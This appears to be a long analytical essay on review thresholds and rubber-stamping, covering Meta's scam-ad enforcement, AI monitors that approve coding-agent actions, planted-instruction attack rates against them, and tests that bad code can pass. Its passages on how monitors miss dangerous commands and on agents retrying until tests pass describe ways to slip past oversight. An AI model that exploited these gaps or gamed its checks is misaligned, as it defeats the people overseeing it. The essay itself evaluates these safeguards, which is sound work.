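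According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers was also not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If it did act as a limit, it would have worked very differently from the threshold rule, which counts only losses from mistakes. The manager in charge wrote that the $135 million covered scam ads as well as harmless ones blocked in error, so each correct block would have used up some of it. The $135 million was about 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta estimated it earned every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk. The team could have blocked more than 4% of those ads without exceeding the limit, since other advertisers would have bought some of the freed space.

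Meta's tolerance also varied with the size of the advertiser. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. Ad volume may explain part of the difference, because an account that runs more ads will collect more strikes at the same rate of violations. Still, Meta seems to have been more lenient with larger advertisers, whereas Elkan's bank becomes stricter as the sum at stake grows. One likely reason is that the bank pays for the fraud it approves, while Meta's users pay for most of the fraud on its platforms.

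### One million ads at two thresholds

An invented example shows how much the choice of threshold can affect users exposed to fraud and honest advertisers. A platform receives one million ads, of which 10,000 (1%) are fraudulent. At a 95% threshold, it catches 40% of the fraudulent ads and blocks 0.01% of the honest ones. At a 50% threshold, it catches 80% of the fraudulent ads and blocks 0.2% of the honest ones.

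| | Block at 95% | Block at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent ads blocked | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Fraudulent ads approved | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Honest ads blocked | 99 | 1,980 |
| Honest ads approved | 989,901 | 988,020 |
| Precision | 97.6% | 80.2% |

Lowering the threshold stops 4,000 more fraudulent ads and blocks 1,881 more honest ones. That is worthwhile if blocking an honest ad does less than about 2.1 times as much harm as approving a fraudulent one. If it does 19 times as much harm, the higher threshold is clearly better.

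The best threshold depends on whose costs count. Suppose each fraudulent ad takes $1,000 from users, each blocked honest ad costs its advertiser $500, and each blocked ad of either kind costs the platform $100 in revenue. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 50% saves users $4 million, while honest advertisers lose about $940,000 and the platform loses about $590,000. The gains exceed the losses by roughly $2.5 million, but the platform, which chooses the threshold, receives none of the gains. If it considered only its own revenue in this example, it would never block an ad.

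Real platforms have other reasons to block fraud, since it may drive away users and legitimate advertisers. But complaints probably push platforms towards high thresholds, because an honest advertiser soon notices a blocked ad and has reason to complain, while a scam victim may notice the fraud much later and blame only the scammer.

Meta has published results from raising its thresholds in practice, though for posts rather than ads. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had estimated in December 2024 that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. It then began requiring more confidence before removing posts, switched off some error-prone systems and sometimes added more layers of review. Its mistakes in the United States fell by half. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to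 about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to these changes and partly to people sharing more such content.

The increase was small in absolute terms, as Meta said, but it meant between 29% and 50% more violent content than before. Most other categories hardly changed, so in those areas Meta may have avoided many mistakes without letting through much more harmful content. Because Meta changed several things at once, the figures can't isolate the effect of the threshold.

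By the first half of 2026, about 91% of Meta's removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This measure, introduced in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), is precision as defined here. If Meta removed only posts that were at least 95% likely to break the rules, and its estimates were accurate, at least 95% of removals would be correct. So Meta probably removes some posts on weaker evidence than its documents required for banning an advertiser. A lower standard for posts is reasonable, because losing an account is worse than losing a post. The comparison is loose, though, because the removal figures may not reflect machine scores alone.

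### Making platforms pay for false approvals

Governments can lower the certainty a platform requires before it blocks an ad by fining it for false approvals. In 2024 Taiwan told Meta that it would fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. According to the documents Reuters saw, Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to verify its advertisers' identities before the deadlines. Identity checks are separate from fraud scores, but the same incentive applies to both. If wrongly blocking an ad cost Meta $1,800, a $180,000 fine for each false approval would make it worth blocking any ad with more than about a 1% chance of being a scam.

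Meta expected penalties to be smaller than the revenue at stake. In one internal document, it anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. According to another, the $3.5 billion it earned every six months from the legally riskier scam ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The same document said that leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

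The possible cost in Europe is now much higher. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires large platforms to assess and reduce such risks. The Commission found millions of deceptive ads with billions of impressions in the EU. It concluded that Meta had not properly assessed the risk, including from AI-generated images of public figures, and had not put in place measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk. It drew on public evidence, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian authorities.

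Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). It said it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year. The findings aren't final, and Meta can inspect the Commission's file and reply before any decision. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was more than $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be at least $12 billion.

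The Commission doesn't mention the 95% rule in its announcement. It proposes remedies including advertiser verification, better detection and more training for human reviewers, which suggests that it doesn't see the threshold as the only problem.

### Ads the detector missed and ads the rule allowed

A scam ad looks the same to a user whether the detector scored it 5% or 94%, but the score affects how the platform can stop the next one. In the example of one million ads, the 95% threshold lets through 6,000 fraudulent ads. The detector scored 2,000 of them below 50% and the other 4,000 between 50% and 95%. The platform could stop those 4,000 immediately by lowering the threshold to 50%, if it accepted the extra false rejections. Stopping the other 2,000 requires a better detector, which would also catch some of the 4,000 by scoring them above 95%.

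The most direct evidence is a record of each bad ad's score when the platform approved it, along with the threshold and any exemptions in force at the time. Platforms rarely publish such records, but the Meta documents include some of this information. They indicate that much of the fraud came from advertisers whom Meta's warning systems had already flagged. Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more, and told Reuters that it later cut ties. Poor detection can't explain why those ads continued to run after Meta had examined them.

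Exemptions can have the same effect as a high threshold. When automated systems flagged ads bought through Meta's main Chinese agencies, Meta left the ads running until a person had reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. According to one internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. The overloaded queues described earlier are much more dangerous under such a policy, because flagged ads keep running while they wait for review. Stone said that over 18 months Meta's automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads submitted through Chinese partners, usually before users saw them.

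A third reason scam ads got through is that some didn't break Meta's written policies. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as major technology companies. If the written policy permits an ad, neither a better detector nor a lower threshold will block it. Meta's record includes weak detection, lenient rules and gaps in policy, and the published documents don't show how much fraud each one let through.

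People outside a company can learn a little by submitting the same harmless test ad through different kinds of account. If the platform blocks it in one and runs it in the other, how the detector rated the content is unlikely to be the reason. Horwitz did something similar with ads promising an implausible 10% return a week. The ads reached more than 20,000 people through agency accounts, whereas an early test without agency protection confirmed that Meta often shut down flagged ads at once. This suggests the exemption made the difference, but the test was small and uncontrolled. A company can learn much more by running its detector on old ads it now knows to be good or bad, then counting how many more of each a lower threshold would have blocked.

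Coding agents show the same difference. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. To catch them, it would have needed a better understanding of what the user had agreed to or a stricter rule for doubtful cases, and getting better at recognising dangerous commands would not necessarily have helped.

### When every warning takes up someone's time

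OpenAI's code reviewer usually faces a milder choice than Meta's systems, because it comments on a pull request and leaves the decision to a person. But every comment takes time to check, even a correct one. Trębacz includes that cost in a formula for the value of a comment. Let $q$ be the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ what the team saves by learning about a real problem, $V$ the cost of checking the comment, and $F$ the additional damage from a wrong one. The value of the comment is then

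$$qS - V - (1-q)F.$$

The comment is worth making if this value is positive, which happens when

$$q > \frac{V + F}{S + F}.$$

If checking took no time, this would be the same rule as for blocking an ad. Suppose instead that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour of the team's time is worth making if it is at least 21% likely to be correct. If the team would lose only six minutes, the threshold rises to 94%. If it would lose two, the threshold exceeds 100%, so the reviewer should stay silent even when it is certainly right. OpenAI's example of such a problem is a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

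OpenAI deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy. A calculation for a single comment can easily miss this effect. In an invented example, one reviewer finds 80% of serious bugs but half the engineers ignore it, while another finds 60% and nine in ten engineers read its comments. The first leads engineers to 40% of the bugs and the second to 54%. OpenAI describes its balance as an opinionated guess, and teams can change it with instructions that range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

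During training, OpenAI makes the opposite choice and uses automated checks to catch as many errors as possible in the code a model is learning to write. False alarms matter less here because no engineer has to read each warning. The checks can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what a developer wanted. But false alarms can still be harmful, because the model may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code to pass the checks. OpenAI therefore separately trains the reviewer it gives to engineers.

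Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better reviewer can reduce both. OpenAI found that letting a model explore the whole repository and run code, instead of showing it only the proposed change, helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Until a reviewer is nearly perfect, a high threshold makes a review without comments harder to interpret. Trębacz warns that teams could start treating one as a guarantee of safety, when the model may have found a possible bug and judged it too uncertain to mention.

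## Rubber-stamping: approval without examination

Rubber-stamping means approving something without an examination that could have led to a refusal. A reviewer who barely looks leaves the same record as one who looks closely and finds nothing wrong, so outsiders can rarely tell them apart.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

If 1% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. A reviewer who refuses one request in a hundred at random also approves 99%, but catches almost nothing. With $p$ as the share of bad requests, $r$ as recall and $f$ as the false-rejection rate,

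$$\text{approval rate} = p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f).$$

When $p$ is 1%, going from catching nothing to catching everything lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. A slightly higher false-rejection rate would have the same effect.

A high approval rate is more suspicious when bad submissions are common, as they may be in code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites a set of 6,973 patches for Django, a web framework. All had passed their tests, but the SWE-ABS benchmark rejects 1,162 of them, or one in six. If those rejections are right, a reviewer who approved 99% of such patches could catch at most 6% of the bad ones.

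A seeded test measures recall directly. The tester places a known bad item among ordinary submissions and records whether the reviewer catches it. A complete test also needs known good items, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every bad one. The Django study therefore gives AI reviewers both wrong and correct patches and averages their success rates on the two. A reviewer that approved everything or refused everything would score 50%.

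### A seeded test of people and a classifier

Anthropic published a seeded test of human reviewers in August 2026, in its announcement that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

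The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers refused only six that it missed. The margin of error on the testers' refusal rate is about two percentage points either way.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect fatigue, but it may also reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Fatigue from the session can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because those who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six.

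Real users approve 97% of single permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. Anthropic thinks the 97% suggests that users click reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts are probably safe. The approval rate alone can't show whether they do, for the reason given above. The plan rejections show that users are willing to say no. But people may reject a harmless plan simply because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful plans.

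Many users also set their tools to skip approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found that a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". Without a machine reviewer, these users' commands would often run with no review.

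The test has several weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command wouldn't have harmed their work, and they may have been less careful than usual. Knowing they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. It also gives no false-rejection rate for either side. The 0.4% rate it measured in March makes it unlikely that auto mode did well by blocking indiscriminately, but that figure comes from a different test.

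People would have to be more than six times as vigilant on their own projects to match the classifier, so it would probably still lead in a more realistic test, though perhaps by a smaller margin. Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. However, users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm among all sessions in either mode.

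### How Auto-review can approve 99% and still catch 90%

OpenAI's Auto-review judges Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. In tests that Trębacz and colleagues published in April 2026, it approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's staff, but refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overeagerly did something harmful, such as transferring data or weakening security without permission. These refusals suggest that its high approval rate isn't the result of rubber-stamping.

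The two figures are compatible because they come from different sets of requests. Out of 10,000 real requests, Auto-review would refuse 90. If 10 of the 10,000 are dangerous and it catches nine of them, the other 81 refusals are mistakes. If 100 are dangerous and it catches 90, none of the refusals are mistakes. The published figures fit both cases, so precision could be 10%, 100% or anything in between. If Auto-review catches real dangers as often as synthetic ones, no more than about 1% of real requests were dangerous.

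An approver's performance on invented test cases may not predict its performance on real ones. A person or model that invents a dangerous case knows what the danger is and may make it too obvious, while a real case often depends on what the user meant. In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode's miss rate was about three times as high on real overeager actions as on artificial data leaks. This is weak evidence at best, because the two sets contained different kinds of action and the real set was small.

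The choice of cases also affects the measured refusal rate. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review refused 99.3% of synthetic requests that resulted from planted instructions when they counted three categories: running an attacker's code, leaking secrets and uploading data. The figure fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that recall depends on somebody's view of what counts as dangerous.

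An outside test gave a less flattering result. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. According to Anthropic, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against Codex with full access, 5.83% with Auto-review, and never against auto mode. By that measure, Auto-review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This isn't directly comparable with the 99.3% figure, because some attacks may never have produced a request for Auto-review to judge. Anthropic, which paid for the test, also competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

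Synthetic cases can also make a reviewer look worse than it is. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to find auto mode's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary work, where few actions are so malicious.

### Agent-written code that nobody visibly reviewed

Pull requests provide a public record of approvals on real projects, though without seeded errors. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests that people had made with coding agents on open-source GitHub projects. They singled out contributors without prior code ownership, meaning that none of the project's existing lines were theirs. They report that about 80% of the AI-assisted changes accepted from these contributors had no explicit review, meaning that nobody except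 the submitter and automated tools had commented.

Their own counts give a higher figure, 87% (11,817 of 13,618). The figure for AI-assisted merges by all contributors is 79%, which may be where "about 80%" comes from. Among merged changes that non-owners wrote without AI, only 23% had no such review. The AI-assisted ones merged in about four hours on average, compared with 3.7 days for the others.

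*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) analysed 33,596 agent-written pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset that most of these studies share, and found that teams had merged 71.5% of them. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged ones by hand and found no visible human involvement in 79% of them, meaning neither feedback that led to changes nor a reviewer's own edits. The pattern varies greatly between agents.

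| Agent | Share merged | Median time to a decision | Merged changes with visible human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | Under 1 hour | 1 of 167 |
| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours | 25 of 107 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours | 29 of 49 |

Codex accounts for about two-thirds of the dataset, so overall averages mostly describe Codex. The differences between tools could reflect how careful people were, how good the code was, or where each tool's users normally look at its work. A Codex user could read the finished change inside Codex before opening a pull request, whereas Copilot did much of its work after the pull request was open.

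*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that pull requests reviewed only by AI were merged less often than those reviewed only by people. It compared pull requests that had comments but no formal decision from a reviewer. Teams merged 127 of the 281 that only AI tools had commented on (45.2%) and 804 of the 1,176 that only people had commented on (68.4%). The AI tools in this dataset could comment but not approve, so these merges aren't evidence of rubber-stamping by AI.

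They don't show that the AI comments were poor either. People may simply have ignored changes that didn't interest them, leaving only automated comments. Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for the abandonment, because in 60% of the abandoned AI-only cases fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem. But they didn't examine the comments on AI-only changes that teams merged, which might have been just as noisy.

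### Did the review happen somewhere else?

A missing review record doesn't prove that nobody read the code. The person who ran the agent may have checked its work before submitting it, or colleagues may have discussed it in a chat. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Among merged pull requests, submitters had merged 77.5% of the agent-written ones themselves, compared with 57.6% of the human-written ones. Anyone who can merge a change has authority over the project, so some of the apparent newcomers in Gao and colleagues' data were probably team members.

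Gao and colleagues' data also include changes that agents submitted through their own bot accounts, with no person named as the submitter. Only 83 of the 4,751 merges in this group lacked a human comment or review. If projects were approving AI code without examining it, they should have done so here too, so it looks as though teams skipped visible review mainly when a person had put their name to the change. However, some of the comments on the bots' changes may have been instructions to the agent rather than criticism of its code.

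The share of pull requests that go unreviewed also depends on which projects are counted. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of agent-written pull requests, and most of the reviewed ones had reviews only from AI. But in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 28.9% of the agents' and 34.5% of the people's had no review. By their counts, a human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were commands to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on people's changes.

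*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 projects over a longer period. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written changes had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% or so for human-written changes. The 80% figure therefore describes an early period rather than current practice. If developers had been reviewing everything all along without recording it on GitHub, the drop would be hard to explain, unless they moved their reviews onto GitHub within a few months.

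The remaining difference depends on who counts as a reviewer. The next table gives Agarwal and colleagues' averages across projects for the whole period.

| Who reviewed the merged change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who submitted it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Independent review covered 65.5% of agent-written changes, compared with 48% of human-written ones, if the agent counts as the author and the person who ran it as an independent reviewer. If the agent is only a tool, that person was checking their own work, and the agents' figure falls to 25.4%. Their review is probably better at catching mistakes than a check of their own code but worse than a fully independent review, because they didn't write the code but may share the misunderstanding that went into the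 instructions.

The rival explanation is therefore partly right. The records show that a second person often took no part, but not how carefully the first person looked. Agarwal and colleagues also found that projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests teams were deciding where review mattered.

A record of approval can be just as uninformative. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines Manji's own company, a London financial software startup whose rules require approval from someone other than the submitter. All 263 merges into the main code between 3 and 16 October 2026 met that requirement. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. The agent sometimes passed on Manji's decision and sometimes made its own, but nobody recorded which. Manji concludes that the people or agents who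 made those 71 decisions can't be identified, but this doesn't mean that no human made them.

### Fatigue

Reviewers can approve without looking properly for at least three reasons: they are tired, an earlier reviewer found no problems, or refusing is usually more trouble than approving. Replacing the reviewer with a machine affects each of these differently.

Fatigue here includes habituation, in which people stop looking after a long run of harmless submissions. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the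 reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

Approvals may instead have risen because the agents' code improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this but favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That isn't strong evidence, since better code would also earn more approvals and need fewer comments. Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that the effect remains after accounting for the size of the change. But each reviewer gained experience as the months passed, so the effects of experience and time are hard to separate, and neither study measured the quality of the code.

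A machine reviewer seems to remove this cause. Auto mode's catch rate in the August test didn't depend on session length, and a classifier doesn't get bored after judging hundreds of commands.

### An earlier clean verdict

A reviewer who knows that something has already passed a check has less reason to examine it. At Manji's company, one engineer left line-by-line reading to AI reviewers and automated tests, and described re-approving an updated but otherwise unchanged pull request as "close to zero effort". Such an approval adds little protection if the earlier check was wrong, though it may be a sensible use of time. This engineer and another both said that their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data. In one case, an engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automated checks had passed.

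This evidence comes from two people, and none of these studies varied whether reviewers saw an earlier verdict, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A machine reviewer is still prone to rubber-stamping if its input includes earlier verdicts. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier, which removes one source of reassurance. But the classifier does see the user's messages, and some of its misses occurred because it treated an earlier approval as covering a new action. Adding a machine reviewer can also make people more prone to rubber-stamping, because anyone who reviews after it has another approval to rely on.

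### Refusing costs more than approving

Approving a prompt takes one click. Refusing it usually means reading the command, explaining the objection and waiting for the agent to try something else. Careless approval can even be rational. Suppose that examining a request takes time $e$, that a share $p$ of requests are bad, that examination catches a share $r$ of those, and that each one missed costs the reviewer $L$. Examining is worthwhile only if

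$$p\,r\,L > e, \qquad\text{or}\qquad L > \frac{e}{p\,r}.$$

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a 30-second examination catches 80% of them, reading every prompt saves time only if a dangerous command would set the user back more than about ten hours. For a pull request with a one-in-six chance of being wrong, a ten-minute review with the same catch rate saves time if a mistake would waste more than 75 minutes. Anthropic's testers had almost nothing to lose, so by this calculation they had little reason to read anything. Real users could lose far more than ten hours of work, and other people may bear part of the damage, which the user's calculation leaves out.

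Code reviewers can also put off the decision. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents said they would defer, redirect or reject AI-written changes that lacked a clear reason, good testing or a person who took responsibility. They may act differently when they have a full queue, but Yu and colleagues found that the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience. A permission prompt makes delay harder, because the agent stops until the user answers.

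A machine reviewer removes much of the burden that careful review places on an individual. It can read every command in full, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of Auto-review's refusals, without interrupting anyone. But the company that builds the reviewer still has a reason to favor approvals when it sets the threshold, because it probably hears more about needless refusals than about dangerous approvals, as an advertising platform does.

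The preference can also enter through the data. OpenAI measured Auto-review's 99.1% approval rate on requests that its own staff had approved, and treated a high rate as a sign of usability. If some of those staff approved requests without reading them, tuning the reviewer to agree with them more often would train it to do the same. Trębacz and colleagues don't report tuning it that way, and if they did, their separate tests on dangerous cases would help reveal the problem.

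## Passing the check without meeting the standard

A reviewer can examine every submission carefully and still approve bad ones if it checks the wrong thing. Reviewers usually can't directly measure what people care about, such as whether an app is honest or whether code does what its user wanted, so they rely on a proxy check, a measurable test that stands in for the real standard. Alibaba's Qwen team, which trains coding models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that every check on an AI's code is a proxy, because people often can't say exactly what they want until they see a wrong answer and notice what they left out.

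### Why a check and its standard come apart

Some checks are incomplete, so even honest work can pass without meeting the standard. In other cases, submitters learn what the check tests, or a developer trains or selects a system to pass it. This division is an inference, and real cases often mix the causes, but it matters for choosing a remedy. Keeping a test secret makes it harder to learn but doesn't help if the test omits a requirement. Apps that developers alter after approval are a separate problem, since the version the reviewer saw may have met the standard.

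An agent can get wrong work approved without cheating if it tries repeatedly and submits whatever passes. Suppose a coding agent faces a task it can't do, and each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing the tests. If it can make 20 independent attempts and submit any that passes, the chance of a false approval rises from 5% to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Training on test results adds to the problem, because it rewards wrong attempts that passed and makes similar ones more likely.

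### What maintainers thought of code that passed

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often code that passes automated tests would satisfy the people responsible for the project. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on problems that users of open-source Python projects reported. For each task, a model receives the report and the project's code, but not the tests used to grade its change.

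METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what to merge, from three of the projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They judged 296 changes that five models had written for 95 tasks. METR's sample sizes imply that 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI. It asked them to review as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the project's automated checks and were to ignore missing tests.

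The maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Across all tasks, the adjusted merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. The tests never measured style or adherence to the project's conventions, and some changes were rejected for those reasons. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, even though the tests were supposed to catch such failures.

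The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although their projects had merged every one of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%. This is correct if maintainers accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones. If they also accept a share $u$ of the bad ones, and $s$ is the share of changes that are good, then

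$$\text{observed acceptance} = 0.68\,s + u(1-s).$$

With $u$ at 10% and an observed rate of 34%, $s$ is only 41%, so METR's adjustment may overstate the models' performance. The adjustment could instead be too small, because maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written changes and accepted them more readily. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 54% to 80%. An observed rate of 34% could then mean an adjusted rate anywhere between about 43% and 63%. METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty, so "about half" is a rough figure.

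The figure is also a prevalence, the share of approved changes that are bad, rather than a false-approval rate, the share of bad changes that are approved. Suppose a model submits one change for each of 100 tasks and 60 pass the tests. If half of those 60 are bad, the prevalence is 50%. If the 40 that fail are all bad too, the tests have approved 30 of 70 bad changes, a false-approval rate of 43%.

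METR cautions that the agents had no chance to revise their work, whereas a human developer would normally respond to a maintainer's comments. It doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and it thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. But the caveat about revision matters less where passing the tests leads straight to a merge, because no maintainer comments on the work.

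The same tests also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or instructions for 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested.

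This matters for METR's 24-point gap because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR found a valid change among the failures in only one of 27 tasks, but it didn't choose those tasks at random. If the tests rejected more good work than that, the true gap is smaller. The finding about changes that passed doesn't depend on this assumption.

### A forbidden string in Python

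Apple's automated review made similar false rejections in 2024. *Python grapples with Apple App Store rejections* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that Apple rejected some apps after their developers upgraded them from Python 3.11 to 3.12. The standard library that comes with the Python programming language contained the text "itms-services". Web addresses that begin this way ask Apple's store to install another app, and Apple forbids apps in its Mac store from using them.

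The library only read such addresses, and many apps would never use that part of it. But in its rejection notice, Apple said that the app used the address to install an app, according to a developer in *Handling incompatibilities with App Store review processes*, a discussion on Python's forum. As far as the developers could tell, Apple was searching for the string itself, whose presence was a poor indication of what the app did.

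Eric Froemling, who reported the problem to Python, didn't learn which files Apple objected to until he appealed. Python's developers settled on a build option that leaves out the offending code. The option helps developers get their apps approved, but it doesn't make users safer, because the code was harmless. Honest submitters had learned how to pass the check, and the main result was more work for volunteers.

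Another developer, Alex Gaynor, had suggested accepting such workarounds only temporarily, and only after someone had complained to the company responsible. Russell Keith-Magee, who started the discussion, saw little hope in complaining, because Python had no channel that was likely to get Apple to change its policy.

### Regulators' searches and Meta's clean-up

Platforms can also learn how outsiders check them. According to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), Japanese regulators were judging Meta's handling of scams by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads, repeated those searches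 and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

By the end of the effort, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. The documents describe the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". A prominent Japanese legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rules Meta had feared, though Reuters doesn't establish that the clean-up was the reason. Meta then used the tactic in other countries, with lists of keywords chosen to match what regulators there might search for.

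Stone, Meta's spokesman, said this was not misleading because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

Stone is right that the deletions removed real scams, but they also made the regulators' searches a less reliable measure of how many scam ads remained. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 reduces the total by 5%, but the same searches now find none. A lower threshold for banning advertisers would have caught scams whether or not a regulator was likely to search for them. The fall in user reports is better evidence of a general improvement, because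 it doesn't depend on the library searches.

A regulator can protect its measurement by choosing searches that the company can't predict, or by examining a random sample of ads. Taiwan built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform. Taiwan's digital ministry said that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% over the past year. But even an accurate national count can overstate the overall benefit. Meta found in experiments that its ad system redirected fraudulent ads away from users in Taiwan to users in other countries.

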